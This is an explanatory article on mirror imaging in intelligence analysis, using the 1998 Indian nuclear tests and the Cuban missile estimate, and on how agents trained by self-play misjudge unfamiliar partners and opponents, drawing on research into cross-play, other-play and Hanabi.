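# Self-play training and mirror imaging: how agents trained against copies of themselves misjudge unfamiliar opponents

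## Mirror imaging, self-play and resolve

Mirror imaging is the mistake of assuming that an adversary reasons, values things or sees the situation the way you do. The term comes from intelligence analysis, where officials use it to explain why governments so often fail to foresee what other governments do. In self-play, an artificial agent learns by repeatedly playing a game against current or past copies of itself, and training reinforces the behaviour that earned more reward. Programs trained this way have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go.

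An agent trained by self-play has only faced copies of itself. When it faces an unfamiliar opponent, whether a person or an agent from another laboratory, it may wrongly expect that opponent to behave as its copies did. This looks much like mirror imaging. The similarity matters most when two sides threaten each other, bargain or try to outlast each other, because the result then depends on how much the other side will bear before it gives way, which political scientists call resolve.

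### Mirror imaging in intelligence analysis

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book that grew out of articles he wrote for CIA analysts, defined mirror imaging as filling gaps in one's own knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as the United States would in its place. Analysts who start a sentence with "if I were running the Indian Government" do so because they don't know how the Indian government is thinking. If they had a reliable account of its cabinet meetings, they wouldn't need to imagine themselves in its place. Heuer accepted that analysts sometimes have nothing better to go on, but he objected to their putting much confidence in the result.

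He gave a small example from 1977, when American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew the country least, dismissed the evidence because they saw no enemy against whom South Africa could usefully use a bomb. Their reasoning may have been sound, but it applied American ideas about strategy to South Africa.

On 11 May 1998 India began a series of nuclear tests that no American agency had predicted. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, had just taken office at the head of a coalition. Its manifesto had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", as Best (1998) noted in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress. American officials assumed that parties drop such promises once in office and that fear of economic sanctions would hold the new government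 back. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who reviewed the failure, called this the "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set". The analysts misjudged Indian leaders' values. Those leaders had heard Washington's objections in person that April, but they valued nuclear weapons more than the analysts would have in their place.

Mirror imaging explains only part of the failure. Indian leaders told American officials that they were unlikely to do anything precipitous and that a full review of security policy was under way. They told few people about the plan and hid the preparations from satellites, possibly using what they had learned from an American protest in 1995 about what satellites could see. An analyst who understood the BJP perfectly might still have failed to predict the date. When a reporter asked Jeremiah how much was intelligence failure and how much was Indian secrecy, he said it was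 about equal.

The second case concerns risk. On 19 September 1962 the United States Intelligence Board approved an estimate of the Soviet military build-up in Cuba, which concluded that Moscow was unlikely to base nuclear missiles there. The conclusions survive in *Telegram 78480 from McCone, September 19*, a cable in the files of John McCone, then director of central intelligence. According to the cable, missiles would bring a considerable military advantage, but placing them would show "a far greater willingness to increase the level of risk" than the Soviet Union had displayed so far. This was in effect a judgement about Soviet resolve, and it was shown to be wrong when American aircraft photographed the missile sites on 14 October.

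Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimate, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964). He wrote that his staff had no direct evidence of missiles, so they looked at how cautiously Soviet leaders had behaved in earlier crises. They also reasoned that Moscow must know how angry Americans were about Castro. They doubted that anyone would take such a risk at such poor odds, especially in Cuba, and "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

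This is less clearly a case of mirror imaging than the textbooks suggest. Extrapolating from an adversary's own record is different from asking what one would do oneself, and Kent had Soviet specialists whose job was to reason like the Soviet leadership. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, identified a narrower fault. Kent's team seem never to have checked the assumption that Moscow understood the American mood, and the Soviet leader they imagined was "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor". They had assumed that Khrushchev saw Washington as they did. Kent's article supports this reading. He listed the reasons why a foreign leader will normally act as the estimators expect, and the last is that the leader is well informed.

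Khrushchev's reasoning is still disputed. According to Smith, he thought the United States was aggressive, feared an invasion of Cuba, and calculated that missiles already in working order would stop the Americans from acting once they found out. Jack Davis, who worked at the CIA for half a century, gave a different motive in an essay that Bruce (2016) reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. According to Davis, Khrushchev thought defying American warnings was less dangerous to his hold on power than refusing his generals, who wanted to reduce the American nuclear lead. On either account, Khrushchev thought doing nothing was dangerous, and a leader who believes that will take risks that look mad to someone who doesn't.

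Kent's partial defense was that the estimators had judged the American reaction correctly and Moscow had misjudged it, as Khrushchev showed by backing down on 28 October. That is true, but the estimate was still wrong, because forecasting what an opponent will do includes forecasting the opponent's mistakes.

### Neighbouring errors, and the trouble with hindsight

Mirror imaging is closely related to the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own choices and opinions. In one of four studies reported in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977), students who agreed to walk around campus wearing an advertising board thought most others would agree too, while those who refused thought most others would refuse. Mirror imaging is about what one particular opponent will do, whereas the false consensus effect is about how common a response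 is in a population and doesn't require an adversary or a conflict.

Using oneself as evidence about others is sometimes reasonable, because a person who knows nothing else about a population they belong to still has one example of it. The inference goes wrong when better information is available or when the opponent comes from a different population.

Mirror imaging is sometimes confused with the "mirror image" that the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner described in 1961. After a trip through the Soviet Union, he reported that Russians described America much as Americans described Russia: the other government was the aggressor, it deluded its own people, and nobody could trust it. His term refers to the similarity between these two hostile pictures. Neither side in his account thinks the other resembles itself, whereas an analyst who mirror-images assumes that the other side is like their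 own.

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake of attributing an adversary's conduct to its fixed character while excusing their own side's conduct by its circumstances. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error. Analysts who make it see a fanatic or a born expansionist and overlook pressures that would have moved almost anyone. The same analyst can make one mistake and then the other. Ross and colleagues found that people regard responses unlike their own as rarer and more revealing of the person who gives them. So when an opponent does something the analyst would never have done, it is easy to call the opponent irrational. Best found this habit persistent in American intelligence, and he listed Pearl Harbor and the Cuban missiles among the cases where analysts had discounted a move because it looked illogical.

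All these diagnoses were made after the event, and people who know an outcome are bad judges of how things looked beforehand. *Individual Reasoning* (Spellman, 2011) describes experiments in which people read about the events before an obscure battle between the British and the Gurkhas. Some were told that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had, and all were then told to ignore the result. They were still more likely to say that the outcome they had read was to be expected, and that people who didn't know the result would guess it. Best admitted that he was judging the Indian failure with "20/20 hindsight". In the Cuban case, the CIA's inspector general reviewed more than a thousand reports and found eight that might have pointed to missiles. Kent thought two or three of the eight should have raised the alarm, but none of those had arrived by 19 September.

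Selection is, if anything, the more serious problem, because commissions investigate failures. Kent maintained that his office had correctly forecast the behavior of foreign governments in hundreds of cases while assuming that their leaders were sane, advised and informed, and nobody held an inquiry into those successes. McCone believed as early as August 1962 that the Soviets would put missiles in Cuba. He may have avoided the error, or he may have been one of many people guessing and happened to be right. The historical cases establish that mirror imaging happens and can do serious harm, but they can't show how often it misleads. Artificial agents are easier to study in this respect than governments, because researchers can define failure in advance, pair an agent with unfamiliar agents thousands of times, and count the failures.

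### Terms from game theory and machine learning

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action given what it has observed. A driver who brakes for a yellow light when she is far from the junction and carries on when she is close has a policy, even if she can't put it into words. Her policy works only if the cross traffic waits for green. Similarly, a trained agent's policy may contain no explicit description of the other side and still work only if the other side behaves in a certain way. The term "opponent model" covers both the expectations an agent stores and those its choices only imply.

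Self-play resembles a chess player who practises alone and turns the board round after every move. Heuer remarked that chess players see their own options fairly well but find it much harder to see the board as their opponent does. Turning the board helps somewhat, because the player sees the position from the other side. But she still chooses the moves for both sides, so she won't meet an idea that she would never have had herself.

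Cross-play tests how well agents play with unfamiliar partners. Researchers train two agents separately and then pair them. Let $J(A,B)$ be the average score when policy $A$ plays with policy $B$. In a cooperative game, where both players share the score, $J(A,A)$ and $J(B,B)$ are the self-play scores and $J(A,B)$ is the cross-play score. If the cross-play score is far lower, as it often is, then part of what each agent learned was specific to its training partner rather than to the game.

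A best response is the policy that earns most against a given policy of the other side. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. With two players and payoffs $u_1$ and $u_2$, the pair $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ is an equilibrium if

$$u_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \ge u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2^*) \quad \text{and} \quad u_2(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \ge u_2(\pi_1^*, \pi_2)$$

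for every alternative $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Keeping to one side of the road is the everyday case. Where everybody drives on the left, nobody gains by switching to the right, and the same holds the other way round. So there are (at least) two equilibria, and nothing in the definition favours either. A motorist who has only driven in Japan has an excellent policy for Japan and a dangerous one for France.

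In a zero-sum game such as chess, whatever one side gains, the other loses. A wage dispute is a mixed-motive game, because the union and the firm want different wages but would both lose from a long strike.

Resolve is how much loss or risk a party will accept before it gives way. In a strike, the workers' resolve is roughly the number of weeks they will go without pay before they accept the firm's offer. It depends on how much they want the raise, how badly each lost week hurts, and what they would lose by giving in. The firm can't observe any of this directly, and the workers have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

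Outsiders tend to overlook what an opponent stands to lose by giving in. In October 1973 CIA analysts judged that war between Israel and its neighbours was unlikely, because they assumed that a shrewd authoritarian ruler doesn't start a war he knows he will lose badly. According to Davis, Anwar Sadat of Egypt was convinced that he would lose power unless he risked one.

Cases like this drew political psychologists to the subject. Deterrence theory holds that a threat prevents an attack when the attacker expects to lose more than he gains by attacking. In the 1970s and 1980s, Robert Jervis, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein objected that this depends on the attacker's own judgment, and that he may weigh the losses differently or not understand the threat as the defender meant it. A government that judges its threats by what would deter itself can therefore misjudge both whether they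 will work and what they will provoke.

### The argument from self-play to misjudged resolve

Put together, these ideas yield an argument with four premises.

1. A self-play agent learns to do well against copies of itself.
2. Its policy therefore rests on expectations that hold of copies and may not hold of anyone else.
3. In games of threat and bargaining, wrong expectations about the other side are costly.
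4. The agent does not correct them in time.

If all four hold, the agent will misjudge the resolve of unfamiliar opponents.

In a made-up example, an agent can demand something worth 10. If the other side yields, the agent gains 10. If the other side resists, the two clash and the agent loses 40. If the agent demands nothing, it gets 0. With $p$ as the probability that the other side yields, demanding is worthwhile on average when $10p - 40(1-p) > 0$, which means when $p$ is above 0.8. In training, the copies yield nine times in ten, so the agent learns to demand and gains 5 on average. Against a stranger who yields only half the time, the same policy loses 15 on average. The opposite error can also occur when the copies seldom yield, because the agent learns not to demand things that a stranger would have given up.

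The argument depends on all four of its premises being true. If each independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. No single experiment tests all four together, so each premise has to be tested separately.

The "therefore" in the second premise needs the most scrutiny. Depending on the game, a policy that does well against copies of itself might also do well against every other opponent, in which case it doesn't rely on any special expectation about copies.

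The fourth premise has some support, at least for human analysts. Heuer cited a study by Abraham Ben-Zvi of five failures to foresee a surprise attack. Whenever reports of enemy preparations contradicted the analysts' strategic assumptions, the analysts kept their assumptions. More data doesn't necessarily help either. Heuer also described an experiment in which eight experienced racing handicappers predicted the results of 40 races with 5, 10, 20 and then 40 items of information about each horse. Their confidence rose at every step, but their average accuracy did not change. Davis recorded a supervisor's explanation of the 1973 failure. The supervisor said his analysts had decided not to panic until they saw a certain sign, then waited for a second and a third, and the war had begun by the time they saw the third.

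How far this carries over to machines is uncertain, because the two errors begin differently. The analyst mirror-images even though he knows that other kinds of people exist and could read their newspapers or hire someone who grew up among them. A self-play agent that expects a copy of itself is generalising correctly from every game it has played. Its error may be easier to correct because it has no stubborn belief to overcome, but it also has no experience of other opponents to draw on. If its developers freeze the policy after training, it may have no way to learn from the first collision.

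## What a self-play agent assumes about the other side

Self-play training maximises $J(\pi,\pi)$, the average score when the same policy $\pi$ fills both seats. A developer who wanted an agent that does well among strangers would maximise something else,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim P}\,[\,J(\pi,\pi')\,],$$

which is the average score against opponents $\pi'$ drawn from a population $P$. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, stated the goal of cooperating with people this way, with $P$ as the unknown mix of policies that people use. Self-play is the special case in which $P$ contains only the learner's own policy, and so changes whenever the learner does.

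In practice, the training program holds the copy fixed, adjusts the learner to score better against it, and then gives the copy the same adjustment. This is not quite the same as maximising $J(\pi,\pi)$ directly. In a symmetric zero-sum game, every policy averages zero against itself, so there would be nothing to maximise. When both players share one score and can swap seats freely, the two procedures change the policy in the same direction.

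### How training fits an agent to its copies

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, described a game small enough to work through by hand. There are two self-driving taxis, a group of people who want to go home and a group who want to go to work. Both groups are large, so a trip succeeds only if both taxis make it. The taxis score 1 if they drive to the same place and 0 otherwise. If the first taxi drives to work with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, then

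$$J(p,q) = pq + (1-p)(1-q), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 2q - 1.$$

The slope depends only on $q$. The first taxi should go to work more often if the other taxi goes there more than half the time, and less often if it doesn't.

In self-play, $q$ is a copy of $p$. If the random starting weights put both at 0.51, the slope is 0.02, which pushes both taxis slightly towards work. The slope reaches 0.2 when they get to 0.6, and it keeps growing until both drive to work every time and score 1. A second training run that happens to start at 0.49 moves the other way and ends with both taxis driving home, which also scores 1. If a taxi from the first run is paired with one from the second, they score 0 because one drives to work and the other drives home.

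Self-play training ends at a policy that no small change shared by all the players can improve. Emmons and colleagues proved that if the players share one score and are interchangeable, such a policy is a Nash equilibrium, so no single player would gain from even a large change of its own. This supports premise 1, that the trained policy is a best response to its copies. The proof doesn't cover how the policy does with a partner from a different equilibrium.

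It also covers only games with a shared score. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that in games with hidden information or mixed motives, self-play may cycle through strategies without settling. An agent whose training stops partway through a cycle may not be a best response even to its current copy. Premise 1 is therefore weaker for threats and bargaining than for teamwork. This does not make the agent any better prepared for unfamiliar opponents, because it has still trained only against copies of itself.

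Premise 2 doesn't follow automatically either. Emmons and colleagues also considered small groups of passengers, for whom one taxi is enough. The taxis now score 2 if they split up and 1 if they don't. Identical taxis can't agree on who goes where, so self-play ends with each tossing a fair coin, for an average of 1.5. But a taxi that tosses a coin averages 1.5 with *any* partner, since the two will split up half the time whatever the partner does. Premise 2 requires a game in which the trained policy's score depends on its partner.

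### An opponent model that nobody built

An agent's implied opponent model can be defined precisely as the set of opponents against which its choices are a best response. In the earlier demand example, always demanding is a good choice only if the other side yields more than 80% of the time. The agent's copies yielded 90% of the time, but its policy would be the same if they had yielded 85% or 99% of the time. The implied model therefore covers every yield rate above 80%, and always demanding is a mistake against a stranger who yields less often than that.

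The survey's equations show where the model comes from. Let $a$ be the learner's action, $b$ the copy's, and $\psi(s)$ the state $s$ seen from the other seat. The learner then faces a world that moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

$$p^{\pi}(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{b} \pi(b \mid \psi(s))\; p(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

A self-play agent estimates the expected result of each action by summing over everything its copy might do, so it treats the copy's behavior as part of the rules of the world. If the copy backs down when pushed, the agent learns this as the same sort of regularity as a dropped plate falling.

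When players hold private information, the copy also affects what the agent infers. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Let $\tau^i$ be what player $i$ has observed and $\tau$ a possible full history of the game. The player's belief is

$$\mathcal{B}_{\pi}(\tau \mid \tau^i) = P(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi).$$

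The $\pi$ on the right is an assumption about how everyone has been playing, and a different $\pi$ would support different conclusions from the same observations. Hu and colleagues used this to train agents that interpret past moves as if a player choosing at random had made them, while still expecting sensible play from then on. An agent trained this way takes a hint literally. They then repeated the procedure, using each trained policy to interpret moves at the next level. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) reports that a measure of how much these agents read into a partner's move beyond its literal content rose from about 1.6 percentage points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth. The researchers changed the implied model through training alone, without adding a partner-modelling component at any level.

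Most of the argument holds even if a policy has no beliefs and only maps inputs to actions, so that "assumes" is a figure of speech. *Position* (2024), a critique of how researchers test language models for theory of mind, distinguishes predicting what others will do from acting well given what they do, and notes that a policy can do without an explicit model of others. Misjudging an opponent's resolve is a failure to act well. An agent that demands too much of unfamiliar opponents loses just as much whether or not it has beliefs about them.

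There is also some evidence of something closer to belief. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent's policy can work out from its choices how its environment behaves. Offer the agent a choice between two goals, and its first move reveals which one it is more likely to achieve. Enough such choices pin down the probabilities. For an agent that achieves chains of up to $n$ sub-goals at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in recovering a probability $P$ is at most

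$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose we treat a frozen copy of the agent as part of the environment, and the copy yields with probability 0.9. With $n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.1$, we could infer that probability from the agent's choices to within about 0.06.

This theorem doesn't cover most self-play agents, because they learn one goal, winning, rather than many. It also assumes that the agent fully observes an environment that doesn't change. Richens and colleagues proved that no such result holds for agents that look only one step ahead. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that randomise their actions, though randomised agents yield a less accurate model.

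Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained networks with a memory, but no partner-modelling component, to play Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The partners differed in how fast they did two jobs, and the agent could decide which job its partner did. The researchers then used simple classifiers to predict the partner's speeds from the network's memory. At the start of a game, the classifiers did no better than ones trained on random data, but they improved as the agent watched its partner work. They did best on agents that had trained with varied partners, and worse on agents that had trained with a single fixed partner or couldn't influence what the partner did.

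A self-play agent likewise has little reason to learn to tell one kind of partner from another. This suggests that it relies mostly on a fixed habit suited to copies of itself, and only weakly on an estimate of its partner that it revises as it watches.

The objection still has some force. Strangers produce situations that copies never produced, and the agent's choice there may reflect no expectation at all, only whatever the network happens to output on unfamiliar input. It would therefore be a mistake to count every failure with a stranger as mirror imaging, since an analyst who mirror-images has a wrong theory of the adversary, while the agent may have none.

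### What copies share

Copies resemble each other in at least four ways that strangers may not.

Agents that train together share *conventions*. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of two chess players who greet each other, one with an open hand and the other with a fist. Either greeting works if both players use it. Among agents that trained together in Hanabi, a hint that a card is green may also mean that the card is safe to play now, which no outsider could know.

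Copies of an agent share *values*, because the same reward function trained them all. Yu and colleagues set up an Overcooked kitchen in which onion soup takes fewer steps than tomato soup. Their training partners all converged on onions. An agent trained with those partners ignored a player who was fetching tomatoes and spoiled the soup by adding onions. None of its training partners had disliked onions, as an ordinary human partner might. American analysts made a similar mistake in 1998 when they misjudged how much Indian leaders valued the bomb.

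Copies trained together share *beliefs about the situation*. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues observed in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) that standard methods for training agents to work with strangers in effect assume every agent trained on an identical copy of the simulator. They imagined rescue robots from several manufacturers arriving after an earthquake, each with its own sensors and its own reading of the scene. If one robot treats a cracked bridge as passable and another doesn't, they may coordinate badly even though they have the same goal and follow the same rules. This is closest to the Cuban case, where Kent's staff assumed that Khrushchev saw the American mood as they did.

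A self-play agent also assumes that the other side is as skilled as it is. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small cooperative game in which the agent picks a branch and its partner then picks an outcome. One branch gives a reward of 8 if the partner chooses well and 1, the worst outcome in the game, if the partner chooses badly. An agent used to flawless partners takes that branch.

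Values, beliefs, conventions and skill matter unequally for resolve. How long a union will strike depends mainly on values (how much its members want the raise) and beliefs (what they think each week will cost them). Conventions matter when one side has to recognise that the other's last warning really was the last. Skill probably matters least, though a clumsy negotiator can accidentally cause a strike that neither side wanted.

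### Past versions and populations

Developers often train an agent against more than its current copy. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) showed that several standard methods differ only in how they weight a pool of policies. Training against the latest opponent puts all the weight on the newest policy, while fictitious play spreads it evenly over the earlier ones. This adds variety, but every earlier version comes from the same training run and learned from the same reward.

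Older versions also make less demanding opponents. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports that, in a competitive card game, agents trained against their current selves beat agents trained against saved versions by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points in each of three comparisons. The proposed explanation is that an equal opponent exposes mistakes the learner is still making, while an old one often exposes mistakes it has already corrected. So a developer who wants a strong player has some reason to train it against opponents close to its current level, at least in a competitive game.

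*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) goes further by training a new agent with a population of separately trained partners. The population comes from 32 training runs, with three versions kept from each: the untrained network, one that earns about half the final score, and the finished agent. As Yu and colleagues pointed out, the separate runs supply different conventions and the unfinished agents supply different levels of skill, but they all still pursue the same reward. The agent that spoiled the tomato soup was trained with this method. A richer statistical model of the population doesn't add behaviour that the population lacks. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), a model built from simulated partners that never cooked tomatoes produced an agent that never learned to cook them and generalised poorly to people.

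Some populations also lose variety as they train. In the version Carroll and colleagues tested, each round replaced the weakest agents with copies of the strongest that had slightly altered training settings. The resulting agents did much worse when paired with a model of human play than with each other.

An agent trained with a population that covers every convention self-play produces can still learn the wrong strategy for playing with strangers. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, considered a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. The reward is 1 if both pull the same one of the first nine levers, 0.9 if both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. Each self-play run settles on one of the nine at random. The best response to a population of such agents is to pick at random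 among the nine, which matches one time in nine and averages about 0.11. Two strangers who thought the problem through would both pull the tenth lever and get 0.9. The agent never learns to do this because nobody in its population pulls that lever.

An agent trained against past versions of itself or a population of agents meets opponents that differ from it mainly in conventions and skill. These opponents share its values and beliefs, which mostly determine resolve, unless a developer deliberately varies the reward or the simulator.

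### Self Other-Modeling

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues deliberately built mirror imaging into their agents in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In their method, Self Other-Modeling, an agent predicts others by putting itself in their place. The method drew on cognitive science research suggesting that people sometimes do the same.

Two agents could see the whole board but not each other's goal. Each had a network that took in the state of the game, its own goal and a guess at the other's goal, and produced an action. After the other player moved, the agent ran the same network with the same weights from the other's position, and searched for the goal that made the observed move most probable:

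$$\tilde z_{\text{other}} = \arg\max_{z}\; \log \pi_\theta\big(a_{\text{other}} \mid s_{\text{other}},\, z,\, z_{\text{self}}\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the agent's own weights. The agent in effect worked out what its own goal would have been if it had made that move, then used the new guess to choose its next action.

Raileanu and colleagues tested Self Other-Modeling in three games. In the first, each player had a secret colour, and the pair gained points for coins of either player's colour and lost points for coins of a third. Self Other-Modeling agents collected clearly more coins of their partner's colour than of the third colour. Agents trained with three comparison methods collected about equal numbers of each, even though two of those methods predicted the partner's next move about half the time. In the second game, players competed for scarce ingredients, and only one could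 finish its recipe. Self Other-Modeling agents won roughly 75 to 80% of games against the comparison methods, but an agent that was told its opponent's goal beat them by a wide margin. In the third, one player had to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the other, and Self Other-Modeling had a smaller advantage. Across the games, the agents had correctly inferred the other player's goal by the end of about 60 to 80% of episodes.

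Putting oneself in the other's place therefore worked under favourable conditions. The other player drew its goal from the same short list, had the same moves available, and had learned the same game. The method assumed that the other player might have a different goal but would pursue it as the agent itself would, much as the Cuban estimate, in Smith's reading, assumed of the Soviet leader. If an opponent wanted only to stop anyone from collecting coins, the method could still infer only that it was after one of the three colours. Raileanu and colleagues left departures from "the assumption that the other player is just like the self" to future work. *Machine Theory of Mind*, whose system learned its models of other agents from scratch, described their method as assuming that others are "functionally identical to oneself".

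### Projection and biased experience

Self Other-Modeling is closer to the analyst's error than ordinary self-play is, because it uses its own weights to model the other side, much as the analyst uses his own preferences. An ordinary self-play agent relies only on its experience of past opponents, which happened to be copies of itself.

A self-play agent expects strangers to behave as it does because it has only played against copies of itself. The result resembles mirror imaging, in which an analyst assumes that an adversary thinks the way he does, but the agent's error comes from a biased sample of opponents rather than from projection. The difference would show in a bold agent trained only against timid ones. It would expect strangers to be timid because it generalises from experience, whereas an agent that projected its own traits would expect them to be bold. In self-play, the opponents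 share the agent's traits, so both processes lead to the same prediction.

This affects whether a warning could help. An analyst can at least hear one, even if, like those in Ben-Zvi's cases, he doesn't act on it. A network whose only input is the state of a game has no way to receive a warning. Its developers could add an extra input meaning "this opponent is not a copy", but unless that input had varied during training, along with the opponents' behaviour, switching it on would do nothing useful. (An agent built on a language model is a different matter, since it can read a warning and has read about many kinds of people.)

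Even if a warning got through to the agent, it would contain too little information. In the demand example, the agent would learn that the chance of the other side yielding may not be 90%, but not whether it was 50%, in which case it should stop demanding, or 99%, in which case it should carry on. The agent needs evidence about the particular opponent, or about the range of opponents it may meet, and it needs to have learned how to use that evidence. For an ordinary self-play agent, this generally means more training, because its expectations are spread through the whole policy. Self Other-Modeling would be easier to repair because its assumption is in one identifiable place. If a better model of the other player were available, a developer could replace the network that stands in for that player.

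## Cooperative games: agents that fail with new partners

Premise 2 is that a self-play agent's policy depends on expectations that are true of its copies but may be false of other agents. The best measurements of this come from games where the players share one score. Neither player gains by deceiving or outlasting the other, so if two agents do well with their own partners but badly together, the cause must be a mismatch between their policies.

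### The lever game and other-play

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced the lever game, in which nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth lever is worth 0.9. They ran self-play on it 30 times. Agents earned the full point with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

Nothing makes lever 3 better than lever 7. Copies agree on lever 3 only because they are copies, and other-play is a way of training that stops them from relying on this. Let $\phi$ be a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as a shuffle of the nine identical levers. Self-play maximises $J(\pi,\pi)$, while other-play maximises

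$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,[\,J(\pi,\phi(\pi))\,],$$

the average score with a copy whose labels have been shuffled at random. An agent that pulls lever 3 now faces a copy that pulls "lever 3" under its own labels, which could be any of the nine. It scores 1/9. No shuffle moves the tenth lever, because it is the only one that pays 0.9, so an agent that pulls it scores 0.9. Other-play agents duly chose the tenth lever and did as well with strangers as with their own partners.

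However, the strangers had also trained by other-play. When an other-play agent meets a self-play agent, it pulls the tenth lever while its partner pulls one of the other nine, and both get nothing. Hu and colleagues openly assumed that the partner's developer faces the same problem and solves it the same way. This is safer than assuming that the partner is a copy, but it is still a form of mirror imaging.

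### Hanabi

In Hanabi, players build five stacks of cards in order, for up to 25 points, and the game ends early if they misplay three cards. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, varying the network and the random starting point. They had every pair of agents from the same method play 10,000 games.

Agents trained with the leading self-play method of the time averaged 23.97 with their own partners (self-play) and 2.52 with each other (cross-play). In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play, which here meant shuffling the card colours separately for each player, raised the cross-play score to 15.32. An extra training task, in which agents predicted whether each card was playable, raised it to 17.65 without other-play, and the two together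 raised it to 22.07. The self-play scores of all four methods were within 0.2 points of each other, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the differences in cross-play.

Other-play removes only the conventions that depend on labels. One agent trained with it used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours does not remove this convention, and a new partner could not guess it.

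More recent work has surpassed these scores. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) nearly closed the gap by changing one setting of ordinary self-play. Training commonly includes a small bonus for randomness, or entropy, which keeps the agent trying different actions. They made this bonus several times larger, then removed the randomness after training by having each agent always take its most probable action.

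They explained the effect with a small game in which both players receive the number at the row and column they choose:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In ordinary self-play, both players end up choosing the first action or both choosing the second, and earn 2 points. Two agents that settled on different actions lose 2 points when they meet. If the copy picks at random instead, the first and second actions each earn a third of a point on average, while the third earns 1 whatever the partner does. Training therefore favours the third action if the bonus is large enough to keep the copy's choices random.

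| Study | Training | Players | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Self-play | 2 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Hu and colleagues | Other-play and card prediction | 2 | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Forkel and colleagues | Self-play, small bonus | 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Forkel and colleagues | Self-play, small bonus | 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| Forkel and colleagues | Self-play, large bonus | 2 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
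| Forkel and colleagues | Self-play, large bonus | 4 | 24.34 | 24.10 |

So even in a game famous for failures with strangers, whether self-play produces them depends on a setting that developers usually choose for other reasons. The small bonus gave slightly higher self-play scores at every number of players, so a developer who tuned the setting by self-play score would have picked the agents that fail with strangers.

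The larger bonus also has a drawback, which appears in another small game. One player sees whether a hidden animal is a cat or a dog, and the other must guess, for 10 points won or lost. The first player can switch a light on or off without penalty, give up points to reveal the animal, or walk away with 1 point. Self-play agents use the light as a code, and two agents with opposite codes lose 10 points. If the penalty for revealing the animal is 3 points, revealing it earns 7 with any sensible partner, and agents trained with a large bonus learn to do so. If the penalty is 8, revealing would still earn 2, which beats walking away. But agents trained with erratic copies walk away, because they have learned that they can't count on the partner to use the information. The larger bonus has replaced the false expectation that a partner shares their code with a false expectation that the partner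 is unreliable. In Yokai, a newer cooperative game, Forkel and colleagues found that the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

Cross-play tests usually pair agents that were trained with the same code and differ only in their random starting points. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this makes agents look better with new partners than they are. They varied the details of other-play training in Yokai, such as the network type and the learning schedule, and kept the eleven versions that produced competent agents. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 together, against 4.89 for agents from the same version. Small differences in engineering therefore seem to matter little, at least for this method in this game.

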